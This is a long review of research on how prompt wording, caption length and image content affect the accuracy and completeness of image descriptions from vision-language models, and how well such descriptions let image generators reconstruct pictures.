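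A form may also separate facts that belong together. For the mug picture, a model might write "Objects: mugs, teapot. Colours: red, blue. Count: four." Every entry is true, but a reader can't tell which objects are red or how many of the four are mugs. Nobody has checked whether this happened in CaptionQA, but it would explain how a caption could fill in the headings for attributes and counts and still fail to answer questions about them.

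Yang and colleagues also suggest that the headings pushed models to invent details, which the reader then rejected as unreliable. This explanation is less convincing because the reader never sees the image, so it cannot recognise a plausible invention. An invented detail would usually lead it to a wrong answer, but wrong answers rose much less than "cannot answer" responses did.

The format explanation is therefore plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the hint differs from the Simple and Long prompts in several ways. It adds topics, as a list of categories joined by arrows to subcategories. It drops the request for detail found in both other prompts. It also tells the model to skip any aspect that doesn't apply, which could lead it to leave things out. Any of these changes could have caused some of the loss, and the researchers tried only one wording of the hint.

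Some of the headings also make poor instructions. The taxonomy for photographs includes hallucination, and the one for embodied AI includes completeness. Both are reasonable things to test, but it is unclear what a model should write when asked to describe a picture from the perspective of hallucination.

A fairer test of specificity would keep "Describe this image in detail" and add one ordinary sentence, such as "Include the colour and condition of each object, where it stands and how many there are." If that prompt did better than Simple, the problem would be the form of the hint, not its guidance. If not, the guidance itself would be of little use to models that already write 350 words on request.

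### Asking for attributes, relationships and numbers

Developers of image generators already use instructions of this kind. *Lens* (2026) describes a text-to-image model and gives the prompt its developers used to caption their training images. The caption must be a single paragraph of under 500 words, accurate enough to reconstruct the image, and must cover the main objects, their attributes, their relationships and "possibly the count number of each object type". The prompt requires detail and continuous prose, so it avoids the main features that may have caused trouble in CaptionQA. But its use by developers doesn't show that it works better than a plainer prompt.

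No published experiment appears to have compared this full instruction with a simple request for detail. CaptionQA comes closest to testing all three kinds of fact, because its hint covers attributes, counts and spatial relationships. The closest test of the wording is a side experiment in *Multigranular Evaluation for Brain Visual Decoding* (2025), which studies how well other systems reconstruct pictures from recorded brain activity. To score a reconstruction, the researchers have a multimodal model describe it, then compare the objects, attributes and relationships in the description with those in a description of the original.

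LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model, described images using three prompts. The first was "Describe the image in detail." The second added "focusing on visible objects", and the third extended this to "focusing on visible objects and their relationships." Averaged over seven reconstruction systems, the F1 score for relationships rose from 48.7 with the first prompt to 50.3 with the third. The score for attributes fell from 25.6 to 24.4, and the score for objects hardly changed. The differences are small, but relationships improved and attributes got worse for all seven systems. Most of the gain in relationships came from adding relationships to the prompt, rather than from adding objects.

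The model seems to attend more to whatever the prompt names and less to the rest. If so, a prompt that names all three kinds of fact might not improve all three. But the evidence is indirect, because the scores match those from a setup in which LLaVA-1.6-7B described both pictures, so they measure how well descriptions of two different pictures agree. A prompt that made the model mention obvious relationships more often, such as a person standing on the ground, could raise agreement without making either description more complete. None of the three prompts asked for numbers.

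The same researchers found in preliminary tests that "Describe the image in detail" was enough to get LLaVA to cover objects, attributes and relationships, which they think may be because its training data included similarly worded instructions. A model that has learned to answer this request with a full description has less to gain from extra guidance, and an unfamiliar list might even make it depart from what it learned. This could also help explain the CaptionQA results, although it has not been tested there.

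Another approach is to ask for one kind of fact at a time. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) trains models to perceive fine detail using ten narrow prompts, including prompts for counting, spatial layout and the colour of a small detail. The colour prompt tells the model to name a large part of the object, then a small detail on that part, and then the detail's colour, which ties the colour to the right detail. The counting prompt allows the answer "none", and none of the prompts reveals the answer by naming an object in the particular image. Because each prompt covers only one kind of fact, the model doesn't have to sacrifice one kind for another. A researcher could word similar requests this way, but the prompts don't establish whether asking for ten short descriptions yields more than asking for one long one.

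The evidence on newer models is also incomplete. In January 2026, CaptionQA's public leaderboard listed only the 24 models from the original study, with one score each, and these scores match those for the Simple prompt. *CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) scored a more recent set of models on 300 images, using checklists of facts from human-written captions. It measured coverage, the share of listed facts that a caption mentions at all, and precision, the share of those mentions that are correct. Among the open models, coverage ranged from 41% to 69% and precision from 45% to 86%.

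The experiments compare captioning models rather than prompts, but the same two measures could be used to test prompts. InternVL3.5-8B mentioned 46.5% of the checklist facts and got 72.6% of those right, so it correctly stated about a third of them overall. A more specific prompt could raise that share by getting the model to mention more facts or to describe them more accurately.

### How the picture changes the list of attributes

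The effect of asking for attributes also depends on the picture. Wang and colleagues, whose edit from "this cat breed" to "this image" was described earlier, mainly studied the effect of changing the picture while keeping the wording the same. They asked seven models, from Qwen2.5-VL-3B to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for adjectives describing 30 breeds of cat and dog and eight kinds of food. Each prompt either named the breed or food or showed a photograph of it instead. They used only photographs whose subject all the models had identified correctly.

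Showing models a photograph changed the qualities they described as typical of a breed, although a particular photograph should have made no difference to that request. On average, it raised the share of physical terms among the most frequent adjectives for animals from 16.7% to 32.8%. For food, it lowered the share of sensory terms, such as those for taste and texture, from 83.6% to 73.2%. However, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave similar shares of physical terms with and without a photograph among its five to ten most frequent adjectives, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave fewer physical terms with one.

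The framing of the photograph mattered too. Wang and colleagues compared close views of the subject with photographs that showed it in a wider scene, such as a dog during some activity or a dish on a laid table. For each model and subject, they measured the difference between the two sets of adjectives by total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

Here p(w) and q(w) are the fractions of adjectives in each set that are the word w, so the distance is 0 if these fractions are identical for every word and 1 if the sets share no words. The difference was statistically significant in 87 of 210 comparisons for animals and 40 of 56 for food. Close views generally led to more physical terms for animals and more sensory terms for food.

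Framing was only one source of variation, since two close views of the same breed could produce lists that differed about as much as those from a close view and a wider scene. The study measures which adjectives the models used, not whether the lists were complete or accurate descriptions of the photograph.

A request for attributes may bring out more about colour and shape when an object fills the frame than when it is part of a busy scene. An experiment that used only product photographs could therefore overstate what the same request would do for a crowded street. When Wang and colleagues asked about the image itself, the contrast between close views and wider scenes was even larger. The differences were significant for 29 of the 30 breeds with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and for all 30 with GPT-4o-mini. Framing should affect the answers in that case, because a wider scene contains more things to describe.

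## Which errors does a more specific prompt remove, and which does it add?

Asking for more detail usually adds invented objects, because models make more mistakes as a caption gets longer. A prompt also adds errors if it assumes something false or forbids the model to admit doubt. The best evidence that prompts can remove errors comes from questions about where things are, for which instructions to cross-check an answer raised accuracy by six to nine points over an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Rewording the prompt helps much less when a model confuses similar objects while processing the image.

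### More detail, more invented objects

In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had two 2023 models caption COCO photographs using four prompts. They scored the captions with CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIRs, the share of captions that mention at least one such object.

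| Caption type | Prompt | InstructBLIP CHAIRi | InstructBLIP CHAIRs | mPLUG-Owl CHAIRi | mPLUG-Owl CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | "Generate a short caption of the image." | 2.43% | 3.13% | 22.81% | 60.55% |
| Short | "Create a textual summary for the image." | 4.95% | 6.51% | 22.98% | 61.33% |
| Long | "Provide a detailed description of the image." | 27.01% | 60.91% | 26.03% | 71.39% |
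| Long | "Create a detailed textual summary for the image." | 25.80% | 59.11% | 24.25% | 66.31% |

The second and fourth prompts differ only in the word "detailed". Adding it raised InstructBLIP's CHAIRi from 4.95% to 25.80%. Unlike CHAIRs, CHAIRi doesn't rise just because a caption mentions more objects, so the extra objects must have been hallucinated much more often than the few InstructBLIP named in a short caption.

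mPLUG-Owl hardly reacted to the wording. Its "short" captions may not have been very short. If errors were independent of each other, its scores would imply about 3.6 objects per caption for the first prompt and 4.2 for the third, while InstructBLIP's would imply 1.3 and 3.0. These are rough estimates, but they fit a model that writes at similar length whatever the request.

An older test suggests that the length of the reply matters more than how specific the request is. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), the average hallucination rate across three models was 26.3% for "Generate a caption for this image", 34.0% for "Describe this image", and 42.0% for "What is this?", which asks for no detail. Replies to the caption prompt were shorter, and raising the maximum length increased hallucination.

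A token limit tests the effect of length more cleanly, because the prompt can stay the same. *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method for reducing hallucination, tested three unmodified models with captions limited to 64, 128 or 512 tokens.

| Model | CHAIRs at 64 / 128 / 512 tokens | CHAIRi at 64 / 128 / 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14% / 28% / 31% | 6.42% / 8.18% / 8.13% |
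| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 9% / 22% / 52% | 5.26% / 6.72% / 11.05% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8% / 17% / 45% | 3.35% / 5.79% / 9.06% |

The models always chose the most likely next token, so a 64-token caption should be the opening of the 512-token one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 14% of captions mentioned a false object within the first 64 tokens, and 31% had done so by the end. Its CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are false, levelled off after 128 tokens, so mentions after that point were about as reliable as earlier ones.

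The other two models kept getting less reliable. CHAIRi averages over the whole caption, so it understates the error rate near the end. If a full Qwen3-VL caption mentions three times as many objects as its first 64 tokens, about 12% of the later mentions would have to be false for the average to rise from 3.35% to 9.06%. The larger and newer models started out more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but produced more captions with a false object at 512 tokens, perhaps because they wrote more. Every CHAIRs figure is a whole percentage, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, so the smaller differences between models may be chance.

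### Why later mentions are less reliable

One proposed explanation is that a model relies increasingly on its own text as it writes. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that a model relies less on the image as its caption grows.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tried to separate this reliance from length itself. They took captions of 500 COCO images from three older models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, and recorded where in the caption each object appeared, as a fraction of the caption's length. False objects clustered towards the end. The researchers then made two changes:

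- They cropped each image to about a third of its area.
- They added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked the model for other details.

Both changes made false objects appear earlier. The more description the prompt already contained, the earlier they came.

Zheng and colleagues explain this by the model's need to stay consistent with what it has written without repeating it, while also producing something that reads as a complete answer. When it runs out of recognised objects to describe, it adds others that would suit the scene. This happens sooner when the image is cropped or the prompt has already mentioned the obvious objects. In the mug picture, a model that has described the mugs and the teapot has little left to report, so it might add a spoon.

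A simpler explanation for part of this may be that models mention the most obvious objects first and leave small or unclear ones until last. They would then make more mistakes about the later objects even if they relied on the image throughout. Cropping and added description also remove easy objects, so Zheng and colleagues' experiments fit both explanations. *REVIS* offers some evidence that failure to see is not the whole problem. Strengthening a pattern of internal activity associated with visual information lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's CHAIRi from 11.05% to 8.99% at 512 tokens, with no change to the image.

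False objects also often recur when the prompt changes. Zheng and colleagues gave a model five different prompts for each image and found that only about 30% of false mentions were of objects that appeared under just one prompt. Rewording a request is therefore an unreliable way to remove an invented object, and agreement between two captions from the same model is weak evidence that the object exists.

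### Prompts that invite invention

Some prompts push a model to guess. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote one for *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* because ordinary captions were too brief and cautious to supply the errors they wanted to study. Their prompt asks for every object, including tiny ones in the background, along with materials, exact colours, exact quantities and relative positions. These requests resemble the most specific one on the ladder for the mug picture, but the prompt also tells the model to "make bold inferences" about anything unclear and not to answer "unclear" or "I don't know".

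Because Pang and colleagues' prompt bans expressions of doubt, a model that can't tell whether a strap is real or synthetic leather must choose one. With a vaguer prompt, it could have left the material out, and with an equally detailed prompt that had no ban, it could have admitted doubt. Pang and colleagues didn't compare their prompt with a version that allowed "unclear", so the size of the ban's effect is unknown. CaptionQA instead gave models a list of headings and told them to skip whatever didn't apply, and the main drawback was missing facts.

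Errors about fine detail are also hard for readers to catch. Pang and colleagues gave people 15 seconds to find the wrong word in a short statement about a picture. Everyone spotted a false claim that a sky was cloudless, but only 20% noticed that a boat was not made of wood. A detailed prompt can therefore replace an obviously thin caption with one that looks thorough but contains mistakes few readers will find.

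A false claim in the prompt can also add errors. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this with counting. For each of three open models with 7 billion parameters, the researchers kept only the images in which the model correctly counted a given kind of object. They then asked that model to describe one to five more of those objects than the image contained, as in "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three.

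When the image contained two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they accepted the false one in roughly 20 to 40% of cases, mostly when it was too high by one. With more than four objects, they accepted it up to 80 or 90% of the time, and would describe fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. They accepted the false number more often when they had been less confident in their original count, although this link was weak for one of the three models, LLaVA-OneVision.

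The correct count was still available to the models. The researchers disabled three to ten attention heads, which pass information from one part of the input to another, in each model. Averaged over all the false numbers, the share of replies that repeated the prompt's number fell from 43–64% to 1–10%, and the share that gave the true number rose from 31–46% to 71–78%. Disabling the same heads also greatly reduced the copying of false colours. A request to describe "the four red mugs" could therefore lead a model to report four mugs in an image of three, even if it can count them correctly.

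Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, found the same weakness when a question assumes that an object exists. For each image, they chose an absent object that would suit the scene and asked about it in two ways. For a baseball game, for example, they asked in one question whether the image contained a baseball cap, and in another what logo was on the batter's cap. On one set of images, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly said the object was absent 86.8% of the time when asked directly, but rejected the false assumption only 59.3% of the time when the question presupposed the object. For Molmo-7B-D, the figures were 61.2% and 29.1%.

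This matters for anyone who writes a detailed prompt before looking closely at the image, or who uses one prompt for many images. "Describe the pattern on the saucers" assumes that there are saucers and that they have a pattern, whereas "Give the colour of each object" assumes very little.

### Evidence against a simple length rule

Models that write longer captions do not necessarily invent more objects. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) gave six diffusion models 500 COCO images and the prompt "Describe the image." These models begin with a blank sequence and fill in words over many steps, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. MMaDA wrote the shortest captions, at 63.5 words on average, but 39.4% of them contained a false object, the highest rate of the six. LaViDa-LLaDA's captions averaged 109.1 words, and 30.9%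 contained a false object.

This comparison is between different models, so it shows that some invent more than others at any length, but not what happens when one model writes more. The only result on that question comes from another model, Dream-VL, and shows the opposite pattern. With half as many steps, its captions shrank from 76.4 to 55.5 words and its CHAIRi fell from 11.69% to 10.06%. Atabuzzaman and Thomas attribute the drop to the shorter output. Halving the steps also badly damaged the writing, with language errors in 43.8% of captions, so this is a poor test of length alone.

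*Cure or Poison?* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2025) presents a stronger challenge. Its technique, Prompt-in-Image, prints the instruction on a white strip below the picture and sends the model no separate text. With "Describe this image in detail" printed this way, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's CHAIRs fell from 32.3% to 24.7% and its CHAIRi from 8.8% to 6.7%. The paper also claims that the model said more while making fewer mistakes, and illustrates this with a tennis advertisement for which the new caption included clothing colours and small print that the old one lacked. It gives no average caption lengths, so although the lower error rate is well supported for this model, the claim that it also wrote more is not.

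The same technique made the other two models they tried much less accurate. On yes/no questions about whether an object was in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.3%, but LLaVA-1.5's fell from 84.0% to 55.0% and InstructBLIP's from 74.4% to 54.0%. The latter two answered "yes" 99% of the time. A blank white strip made almost no difference, so the printed words caused the drop. Wang, Wang and Cai found that CLIP, the type of image encoder these two models use, gave the printed text far too much attention.

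Prompt-in-Image keeps the words of the request the same and changes only how they reach the model. A request for detail therefore doesn't produce a fixed number of errors. A change that helps one model can disable another, so a tester can't assume that an improved prompt will work on another model.

### What warnings remove

The most obvious way to stop a model from inventing objects is to tell it not to. Nguyen and colleagues wrote eleven warnings, such as "Please don't hallucinate the objects in the image" and an instruction to describe only what is clearly visible. They put a randomly chosen warning before each request to InstructBLIP for a detailed caption. CHAIRi fell from 25.8% to 20.9% and CHAIRs from 59.1% to 45.1%. Coverage, the share of the image's labelled objects that the caption mentioned, also fell, from 71.3% to 63.1%.

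A rough calculation from the combined figures gives about 71 true mentions and 25 false ones per 100 labelled objects in the original captions, and about 63 true and 17 false with the warnings. The warnings therefore removed about one true mention for each false one, and F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.70. They seem to have made the model mention fewer objects without making it much better at distinguishing real objects from imagined ones. One warning is a request for captions without "unnecessary details or peripheral elements", which is the wrong instruction for reproducing an image. The results are averages over all eleven warnings, so a few could be much better than the rest.

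InstructBLIP could evidently name nearly as many real objects with far fewer false ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained a prefix of 20 numerical vectors, placed before the request, and left the model unchanged. The training rewarded captions for both correctness and coverage. CHAIRi fell to 6.8% and coverage stayed at 70.2%, or about 70 true mentions and 5 false ones. The prefix doesn't correspond to words, so no one could type it. The reward also used COCO's own object labels, so some of the improvement may come from the prefix encoding which kinds of object the test counts.

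### Cross-checking where things are

Prompts that tell a model how to work out an answer have worked better than warnings. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Spatial Relations through Constraint-Aware Prompting* (Wu, Liu and He, 2025) tested GPT-4o on questions of the form "Is there a cat left of a rabbit in the image?" It used 600 questions from each of three datasets, split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers, and only images with at least five objects.

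They compared five prompts. The vanilla prompt asked for "yes" or "no". A stronger baseline told the model to think step by step and to fill in a set format for its reasoning. The three constraint-aware prompts also used steps and a format, labelled the two objects A and B, and had the model write down their horizontal, vertical and depth relations in a particular order:

- In the bidirectional prompt, the model states where B is relative to A, then where A is relative to B. If the rabbit is to the right of the cat, the cat must be to the left of the rabbit.
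- In the transitivity prompt, the model picks a third object, C, and first places A and B relative to it. If the cat is to the left of a chair and the chair is to the left of the rabbit, the cat must be to the left of the rabbit.
- The combined prompt uses both checks.

The table gives the accuracy of each prompt. ARO, GQA and MMRel are the datasets, and the GPT-4o figures are averages over five trials.

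| Prompt | ARO, GPT-4o | GQA, GPT-4o | MMRel, GPT-4o | Average, GPT-4o | Average, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 65.1% | 63.0% | 71.0% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| Steps and format | 69.6% | 63.5% | 80.0% | 71.0% | 71.4% |
| Bidirectional | 75.3% | 69.5% | 88.5% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Transitivity | 73.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Combined | 76.7% | 70.8% | 92.7% | 80.1% | 77.2% |

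The combined prompt reduced both kinds of mistake. With the vanilla prompt, GPT-4o accepted about 50% of the false relations and missed 17% of the true ones. With the combined prompt, it accepted about 31% and missed 8%. This is a real gain in accuracy, unlike the effect of a warning that only makes a model answer "no" more often.

The logical checks account for only part of the gain. GPT-4o reached 75.4% with a version of the bidirectional prompt that had it write out only the relation in the question, without the converse. Stating the converse first added a little over two points. Much of the improvement over the vanilla prompt therefore came from making the model reason in steps and write down each relation before answering, which also made the combined prompt about three times as expensive to run.

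A consistency check can't correct a model that is consistently wrong. In one failure, GPT-4o misjudged which side of a horse a building was on, then repeated the mistake when it wrote the relation in the other direction. In another, it correctly placed both a cabinet and a wall to the left of a refrigerator, but that doesn't determine where the cabinet is relative to the wall. Some small open models failed earlier because they didn't follow the instructions or the required format.

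All these questions name two objects and a relation, so the model never has to decide what to mention. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same checks make the positions in a full description more accurate, or whether similar checks improve counts and attributes. To check a count, a model could list the mugs from left to right before giving a total, or count them again from the other end. To check an attribute, it could name the object's colour and then name every object of that colour. These checks would be easy to test against a plain request for counts and colours.

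### When the model mixes up what it sees

A request to mention colours can help only if the model has attached each colour to the right object. Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of matching features to objects the binding problem. If a system represents "red", "blue", "mug" and "teapot" with resources shared by all the objects in a scene, it must also track which colour belongs to which object. People do this by attending to objects one at a time. When they have to hurry, they sometimes report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle.

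Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that models make similar errors for similar reasons. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on tasks adapted from psychology. In a visual search task, each model had to say whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. Every model was always right when the target was a green circle among red circles. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell sharply as the number grew. The green L shares its colour with the Ts and its shape with the red Ls, so the model can find it only by binding colour and shape together.

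The number of objects can't explain this difference, since the images in the two versions were equally crowded. Counting accuracy also depended on more than the number of objects. The models were very accurate for one to five objects and much worse from six upwards, but they did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues interpret this as interference, in which identical objects compete for the same internal resources.

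To predict errors more exactly, the researchers counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. An example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. If the model combines features incorrectly, it may report a yellow X. The researchers asked for structured descriptions of scenes with 8 to 15 objects and measured how far each description was from the actual scene. Errors increased with the number of triplets.

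These prompts were already specific. The counting prompt required a description of the image followed by the number of objects, and the scene prompt required a structured list of what was there. The models still made errors, and the arrangement of the image predicted where the errors occurred. The instructions ensured that the answers contained a number or a list of objects, but not that the number or list was correct.

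The results are from 2024 models, and the point at which counting fails may have changed since. Models still mix up attributes in ordinary photographs. When Wu, Shi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe a photograph of a ribbon-cutting in detail, it described an adult cutting the ribbon as wearing a helmet. The helmet probably belonged to a child standing alongside. CHAIR would not detect this kind of error.

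If the theory is right, telling a model to deal with objects one at a time should help more than telling it to mention their colours, because that is how people avoid the problem. As indirect support, Campbell and colleagues found that processing the image beforehand to reduce interference improved results on visual analogy puzzles. But they changed the image rather than the prompt, and a model that writes about objects separately may not process them separately.

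### Which mistakes could an instruction fix in the mug picture?

Suppose a model describes the three red mugs and the blue teapot as "some mugs beside a teapot". An instruction to give numbers, colours and positions would probably fix most of this. Three objects are well within the range that even the 2024 models counted reliably. The model should also get the colours right, because only the mugs are red and only the teapot is blue. Adding a blue mug to the picture would create a triplet of a red mug, a blue mug and a blue teapot, and the model would be more likely to report a red teapot by mistake. If there were nine identical mugs, the model would still give a number when asked, but that number would be much less trustworthy.

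The chip is harder to get right, because asking for the condition of each object helps only if the model can make the chip out, and some wordings will produce a guess even if it can't. "Describe the damage to each mug" assumes that all three are damaged and could easily lead the model to report three chips. "Say whether any mug is damaged, and say so if you can't tell" avoids the false assumption and the pressure to answer.

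The model might also include the chip but put it on the wrong mug. The three mugs are otherwise identical, so only position distinguishes them, and interference should be strongest in such cases. Going through the mugs from left to right might help, though this is untested. If the model places the mugs to the right of the teapot, asking for the relation in both directions might expose a contradiction, but not if the model has consistently swapped left and right.

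Asking for more detail makes the model more likely to invent the spoon, while asking for only what is clearly visible makes this less likely but could also lead the model to omit the chip. To get a description that is both complete and accurate, a writer could ask for the details first and then have the model check each claim against the picture in a separate request. The question should be "Is there a spoon?" rather than "Where is the spoon?", because models are much better at denying that an object exists than at rejecting a question that assumes it does.

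## Does a fuller description produce a closer picture?

A fuller description produces a closer picture if the earlier one was very short and the generator can draw what the extra words describe. In the most thorough test so far, increasing the limit on each message from 10 to 200 tokens raised the final pictures' rating from about 5 out of 10 to about 7, with most of the gain coming from the first 40 extra tokens. Once a description is moderately detailed, further differences in the text have much weaker effects on the picture. Much of this evidence comes from generators that newer models have overtaken.

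### The Image Reconstruction Game

That test is the Image Reconstruction Game, which Hakimov and colleagues published in June 2026. Only the describer sees the target picture, and it has up to ten turns to correct the generator's drawing. For each new drawing, the generator receives its previous drawing and all the messages so far. The game ends early if the describer replies that it is done or if a model breaks the format rules.

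The first prompt asks for a description that captures every detail and is extremely precise, in at most 200 tokens (about 150 words). It doesn't mention attributes, relationships or numbers. On later turns, the describer may send only the changes the drawing needs.

Each pair of models played 140 games, 20 for each of seven kinds of picture: simple shapes, geometry diagrams, graphs of functions, line graphs, bar charts, pie charts and photographs. The describers were GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-30B. The generators were GPT-Image-1.5 and a Gemini 3.1 model from Google's Nano Banana series. Three models then rated how similar each final picture was to its target, from 0 to 10.

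| Describer and generator | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 | 8.09 | 7.68 | 8.29 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image-1.5 | 7.09 | 6.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3.1 | 7.02 | 6.94 | 7.41 |
| Qwen3-VL and GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.69 | 6.66 | 7.25 |

In Hakimov and colleagues' scores, a good description seems to help mainly when the generator can make use of it. They conclude more broadly that the describer matters most, with GPT-5.2 about one point better than Qwen3-VL. That difference is 0.7 to 1.1 points when Gemini generates the images, but only 0.03 to 0.4 when GPT-Image-1.5 does. In the ratings from Claude, the only judge that wasn't also a describer, changing the generator made more difference on average (about 0.6 points) than changing the describer (about 0.4).

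Whether corrections help also depends on the generator. With GPT-5.2 describing, Gemini's final picture scored higher than its first in 30% of games and lower in 10%, while GPT-Image-1.5's scored higher in 18% and lower in 32%. In one game, GPT-Image-1.5 got a detail wrong even though the description had included it. The target was a graph with a horizontal axis from −4 to 4, and GPT-5.2 gave this range in its first two messages. By the sixth turn, GPT-Image-1.5 had extended the axis past 6, and GPT-5.2 had to ask for the original range again.

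Qwen3-VL accepted the first picture in 61% of its games with Gemini and 76% of those with GPT-Image-1.5. Its corrections were mostly about colour and shape and almost never included numbers, while GPT-5.2's also covered positions, labels and coordinates. Some of Qwen3-VL's corrections asked for no change, such as "The y-axis range should be from -5 to 6, not -5 to 6". A prompt that asked for numbers and positions might help a describer like Qwen3-VL, but nobody has tried it in the game.

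Some content is also hard to put into words. GPT-5.2 rated the best pair 8.8 on hard bar charts and 6.5 on hard graphs of functions. A few numbers and labels specify a bar chart almost completely, but an irregular curve would need a long list of coordinates.

### What a longer message adds

Hakimov and colleagues tested the effect of length by having GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image-1.5 play again with limits of 10 and 50 tokens per message. The last three columns show how often the final picture scored higher or lower than the first, and how often judges who saw both preferred the final one.

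| Tokens per message | Final score: GPT-5.2 / Claude / Qwen3-VL | Higher | Lower | Final picture preferred: GPT-5.2 / Claude / Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.56 / 5.07 / 5.11 | 64% | 10% | 93% / 81% / 74% |
| 50 | 6.63 / 6.23 / 6.85 | 43% | 21% | 76% / 64% / 63% |
| 200 | 7.09 / 6.69 / 7.54 | 18% | 32% | 49% / 46% / 46% |

The first 40 extra tokens added 1.1 to 1.7 points, and the next 150 added 0.5 to 0.7. As messages got longer, the pictures also improved less visibly over a game. A ten-token message leaves out so much that almost any correction helps, while the first picture from a 200-token message needs less fixing and has more details that a later drawing could get wrong.

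Giving the information early also matters. With this generator, one full description worked better than a short one followed by many repairs. At 200 tokens, the average score fell slightly over a game, by 0.07 to 0.40 points depending on the judge. Adding this loss back to the final scores puts the first picture at roughly 7.1 to 7.6, higher than the final pictures at 50 tokens, even though ten messages of 50 tokens can hold more than twice as much text as one of 200.

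GPT-5.2 was told to capture every detail in all three versions, and only the length limit changed. With ten tokens, it would have to leave out nearly everything however the request was worded. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a user replaced "describe this" with a request for attributes, relationships and numbers. An experimenter could test this by holding the limit at 200 tokens and changing only the instruction. Including the Gemini generator would be useful, because these results come only from the pair that gained least from correction.

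### How well the judges agree with people

Three of the researchers also rated the final pictures from GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image-1.5 at 200 tokens. Their average score was 6.0, compared with 6.7 from Claude, 7.1 from GPT-5.2 and 7.5 from Qwen3-VL. For hard bar charts, the researchers averaged 5.2 and Qwen3-VL 8.5, while for easy photographs the researchers averaged 7.5 and Qwen3-VL 7.9. An experimenter who relied on model judges could wrongly conclude that charts are reproduced as accurately as photographs.

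GPT-5.2's ratings had the highest correlation with the human ones, at r = 0.56, followed by Claude's at 0.51 and Qwen3-VL's at 0.41. The people's ratings correlated with each other at only 0.48 on average, but this doesn't make GPT-5.2 a better judge than a person. Hakimov and colleagues probably compared its ratings with the average of the three people's, which is less noisy than any one person's ratings. A fourth person who agreed with the three as well as they agree with each other would correlate with that average at about 0.59.

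People often disagreed with the models, and with each other, about whether the first or the final picture was closer to the target. GPT-5.2 made the same choice as people 61% of the time, and Qwen3-VL did so 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. People agreed with each other 65% of the time.

The gain from 10 to 200 tokens is probably real, because all three judges put it at 1.5 points or more and random errors in single ratings partly cancel out over 140 pictures. The 0.03-point gap that Claude found between the two describers with GPT-Image-1.5 could easily be due to chance.

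### Captions that differ more than their pictures

Two descriptions can be very different and still lead to similar pictures. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe 10,000 images using three prompts that called for increasing detail. The first was "Describe the image." The second asked for a detailed caption, and the third asked for a description of everything visible in the image.

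The researchers trained one classifier to identify which model had written a caption, and another to identify that model from a picture generated from the caption. The first was right 99.7% of the time. The second was right 49.85% of the time on pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, the newest of the four image generators they tried. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. People who tried the same two tasks after seeing 50 examples were right 78% and 42% of the time.

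The captions also differed more in detail than the pictures made from them. When a language model ranked the three captions of each image, it put Gemini's first 84% of the time and GPT-4o's last 72%. Gemini's captions contained an average of 5.2 basic colour words, and GPT-4o's contained 2.1. But when GPT-5 ranked the pictures by detail, the three sets ranked close together, with those from GPT-4o's captions slightly ahead. Tao and colleagues also show cases in which the generator did not follow an explicit instruction. For example, one caption specified a high camera angle, but the resulting picture was at eye level.

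However, the classifier measures a model's signature, not the fidelity of the picture. Suppose three captions describe the mug picture in different styles, but all are complete and correct. A perfect generator would draw the same picture from each, and the classifier could only guess. A low score can therefore mean either that the generator lost information or that the captions differed in ways that shouldn't affect the picture. Some of the phrases that identified models, such as "overall impression" and "image depicts", describe nothing a generator could draw.

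The detail ranking has a similar problem. A generator fills in whatever the caption leaves out, so a short caption can produce a detailed picture in which most of the details are wrong. The missing camera angles are better evidence of real loss, but they are selected examples and don't show how often the loss occurs.

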